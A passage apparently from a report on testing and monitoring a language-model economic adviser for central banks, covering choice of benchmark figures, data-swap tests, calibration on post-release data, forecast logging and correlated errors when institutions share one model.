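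### Choosing the figure to score against

Scoring an estimate requires a true value, and revisions produce several candidates. The choice among them can change which estimate scores better. Suppose that in July 2025 the adviser estimated June's job growth at 108,000, while a rival repeated the published 147,000. The table shows how far off each estimate would have been.

| Scored against | Adviser's error | Rival's error |
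|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 147,000 | 39,000 | 0 |
| Third estimate, −13,000 | 121,000 | 160,000 |
| Figure after the February 2026 benchmark, −20,000 | 128,000 | 167,000 |

The first estimate is the right target for a nowcast such as GDPNow, which predicts the next release. But an adviser that tries to estimate the true state of the economy would be penalised for allowing for noise if it were scored against that estimate. The first estimate is also the figure that GPT-4o recalled almost perfectly.

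The latest available figure keeps changing, so a 2020 forecast scored against it could get a different score in 2027. Older forecasts would also be scored against more heavily revised data than recent ones. A change in definitions, like the one that added intellectual property to investment, could make a good forecast score badly.

Testers can score job estimates twice, against the third estimate and against the figure after the first benchmark revision that covers the month. The third estimate comes quickly, but it can make ranges look more reliable than they are because it keeps most of the first estimate's sampling error. The benchmark figure is better but can take almost two years to arrive. Testers should write down which figure they will rely on before they see any results, or they will be tempted to pick the one that makes the adviser look best.

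### Swapping a first print for its revision

Before relying on the adviser, officials should know how much its advice changes when a figure changes. They can take the briefing data of July 2025, replace the published 147,000 jobs with 14,000 and change nothing else. With the weighting used for the sample briefing, the adviser's estimate should fall from 108,000 to about 40,000. If the estimate falls to 14,000, the adviser is treating the published figure as exact, and if it hardly changes, the adviser is ignoring new data. Officials then compare the change in the recommended interest rate with the change their own rule implies.

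*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), an earlier draft of the same paper, reports a similar test using the August 2025 downward revision of 258,000 jobs. The simulated committee's rate fell 9 basis points, from 4.42 to 4.33 percent, and stayed within the Fed's target range of 4.25 to 4.50 percent. The size of the change is plausible because the revision was about 0.16 percent of all jobs. If output fell in proportion while potential output stayed the same, the Taylor rule would lower the rate by about 8 basis points.

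The experiment can't show how much of the fall the revision caused, because the new data also had a weak July gain of 73,000 jobs and the simulated chair's prompt included an instruction to treat the labor market as softer. A clean test changes only the revised figure and gives the adviser no hint about what the change means.

Swap tests have an advantage over backtests because they measure how the adviser responds to data and so need no real outcome. Testers can use invented figures with a future date, so the model cannot answer from memory, and repeat the test hundreds of times to average out the variation between answers.

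Testers can also present the same figure as a first estimate and then as a second. With a standard error of 82,000 for a first estimate of job growth and 73,000 for a second, the weighting formula turns a published 147,000 into about 123,000 and 126,000 respectively, before accounting for any ground-level reports. An adviser that discounts the first estimate but accepts the second in full is wrong about where the error comes from.

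Another test adds information that should not change the adviser's estimates at all. In the July 2026 version of their simulation, Kazinnik and Sinclair told every agent that the president was publicly demanding a rate 100 basis points lower. The message contained no economic news, yet the committee's rate fell by 9.7 basis points. A demand for a rate 100 basis points higher raised it by 11.5. These demands moved the simulated committee's rate about as much as 258,000 missing jobs had in the earlier version.

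### Checking forecasts on new data

Testing accuracy and calibration requires real outcomes, unlike testing responses to a swap. The cleanest evidence comes from data published after the model's release. Eliseev and Seleznev consider the release date a safer starting point than the developer's stated cutoff. For each date, the adviser should see only the vintages and saved documents available then. Testers should compare its errors with those of simple alternatives, such as a published nowcast or a forecast of no change, because an error of 8 basis points means little on its own.

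A model released in June 2026 could be tested on only about six new job reports by early December. If the adviser's 80 percent ranges contain the outcome only 60 percent of the time, there is still about a one in six chance that at least eight of the first ten outcomes fall inside them, which would make the adviser look well calibrated. With 50 outcomes, the chance that at least 40 fall inside is well under 1 percent.

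Testers can collect outcomes faster by adding forecasts of prices, retail sales and growth. But a strike or a storm can throw off all of these forecasts in the same month, so five series give less than five times as much evidence as one. Officials may have to start using the adviser before the evidence is strong, and they can limit the risk by running it alongside their existing staff forecasts for the first year.

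### Keeping score in use

Once the adviser is in use, it should log every forecast before the outcome is known. Each entry needs the estimate, the range, the recommendation, the dated record of data behind them, the version of the model and a note of which published figure will later serve as the true value. A program fills in the score when that figure appears. Leaving out forecasts that nobody used would bias the record, because officials may have ignored them for being implausible.

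The log should also record what interest rate or budget each forecast assumes. If the adviser warns of a slump and the central bank cuts rates in time, the slump may not come, and the forecast would then look wrong even though it was useful.

Officials should decide beforehand what result would make them stop and investigate, such as fewer than 12 of the last 20 outcomes falling inside the adviser's 80 percent ranges. If the ranges are accurate and the errors are unrelated, that would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time. When the developer replaces the model, the old scores no longer describe the adviser, so staff should rerun the swap tests on the new version and, if possible, keep the old one running beside it for a few months.

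### When many institutions share one model

If several central banks use the same model, their errors cancel out less across countries. Suppose ten central banks each misjudge inflation with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. The typical error of their average is about 0.16 points if the errors are unrelated, but about 0.45 points if they have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, all ten could keep interest rates too low at the same time.

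Using models from different developers may help less than officials expect. Eliseev and Seleznev tested three models from different companies. In 2008, all three gave lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one, and in May 2021 all three gave higher growth forecasts under the real date. Varying the role a model plays has the same weakness. The twelve agents in *FOMC In Silico* had different biographies and leanings, yet together they underestimated the rate rises of 2022.

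If banks and investors use the same model as the adviser, its errors may also appear in market prices and private forecasts, and the adviser could mistake these for independent confirmation. Central banks can watch for this by checking whether their forecast errors become more alike after several institutions adopt one model. The forecasts themselves should be similar, since they describe the same world economy. Each institution should produce at least one forecast with a method that doesn't use a language model, such as a bridge equation.

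### When respondents know that an AI is reading

Businesses may also change what they say once they know an AI system reads every answer. A builder who wants lower interest rates has more reason to exaggerate if the answer feeds directly into an estimate. Others may become more guarded, or use phrases they think the system will detect.

In the earlier example, an index of −20 from the adviser's contacts corresponded to growth of 20,000 jobs. If the contacts begin to exaggerate and the index drops 10 points to −30, the adviser will read the new figure as a loss of 20,000 jobs. With the usual weight on the reports, this lowers its estimate by about 8,000 jobs, or by about 16,000 in a month with no official figure.

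A central bank can test whether an AI reader changes what its contacts report by introducing the reader in some regions before others. If reports from those regions become gloomier than later job figures justify, while reports from elsewhere do not, the AI reader is probably the cause. Staff should then re-estimate the relationship between the index and job growth.
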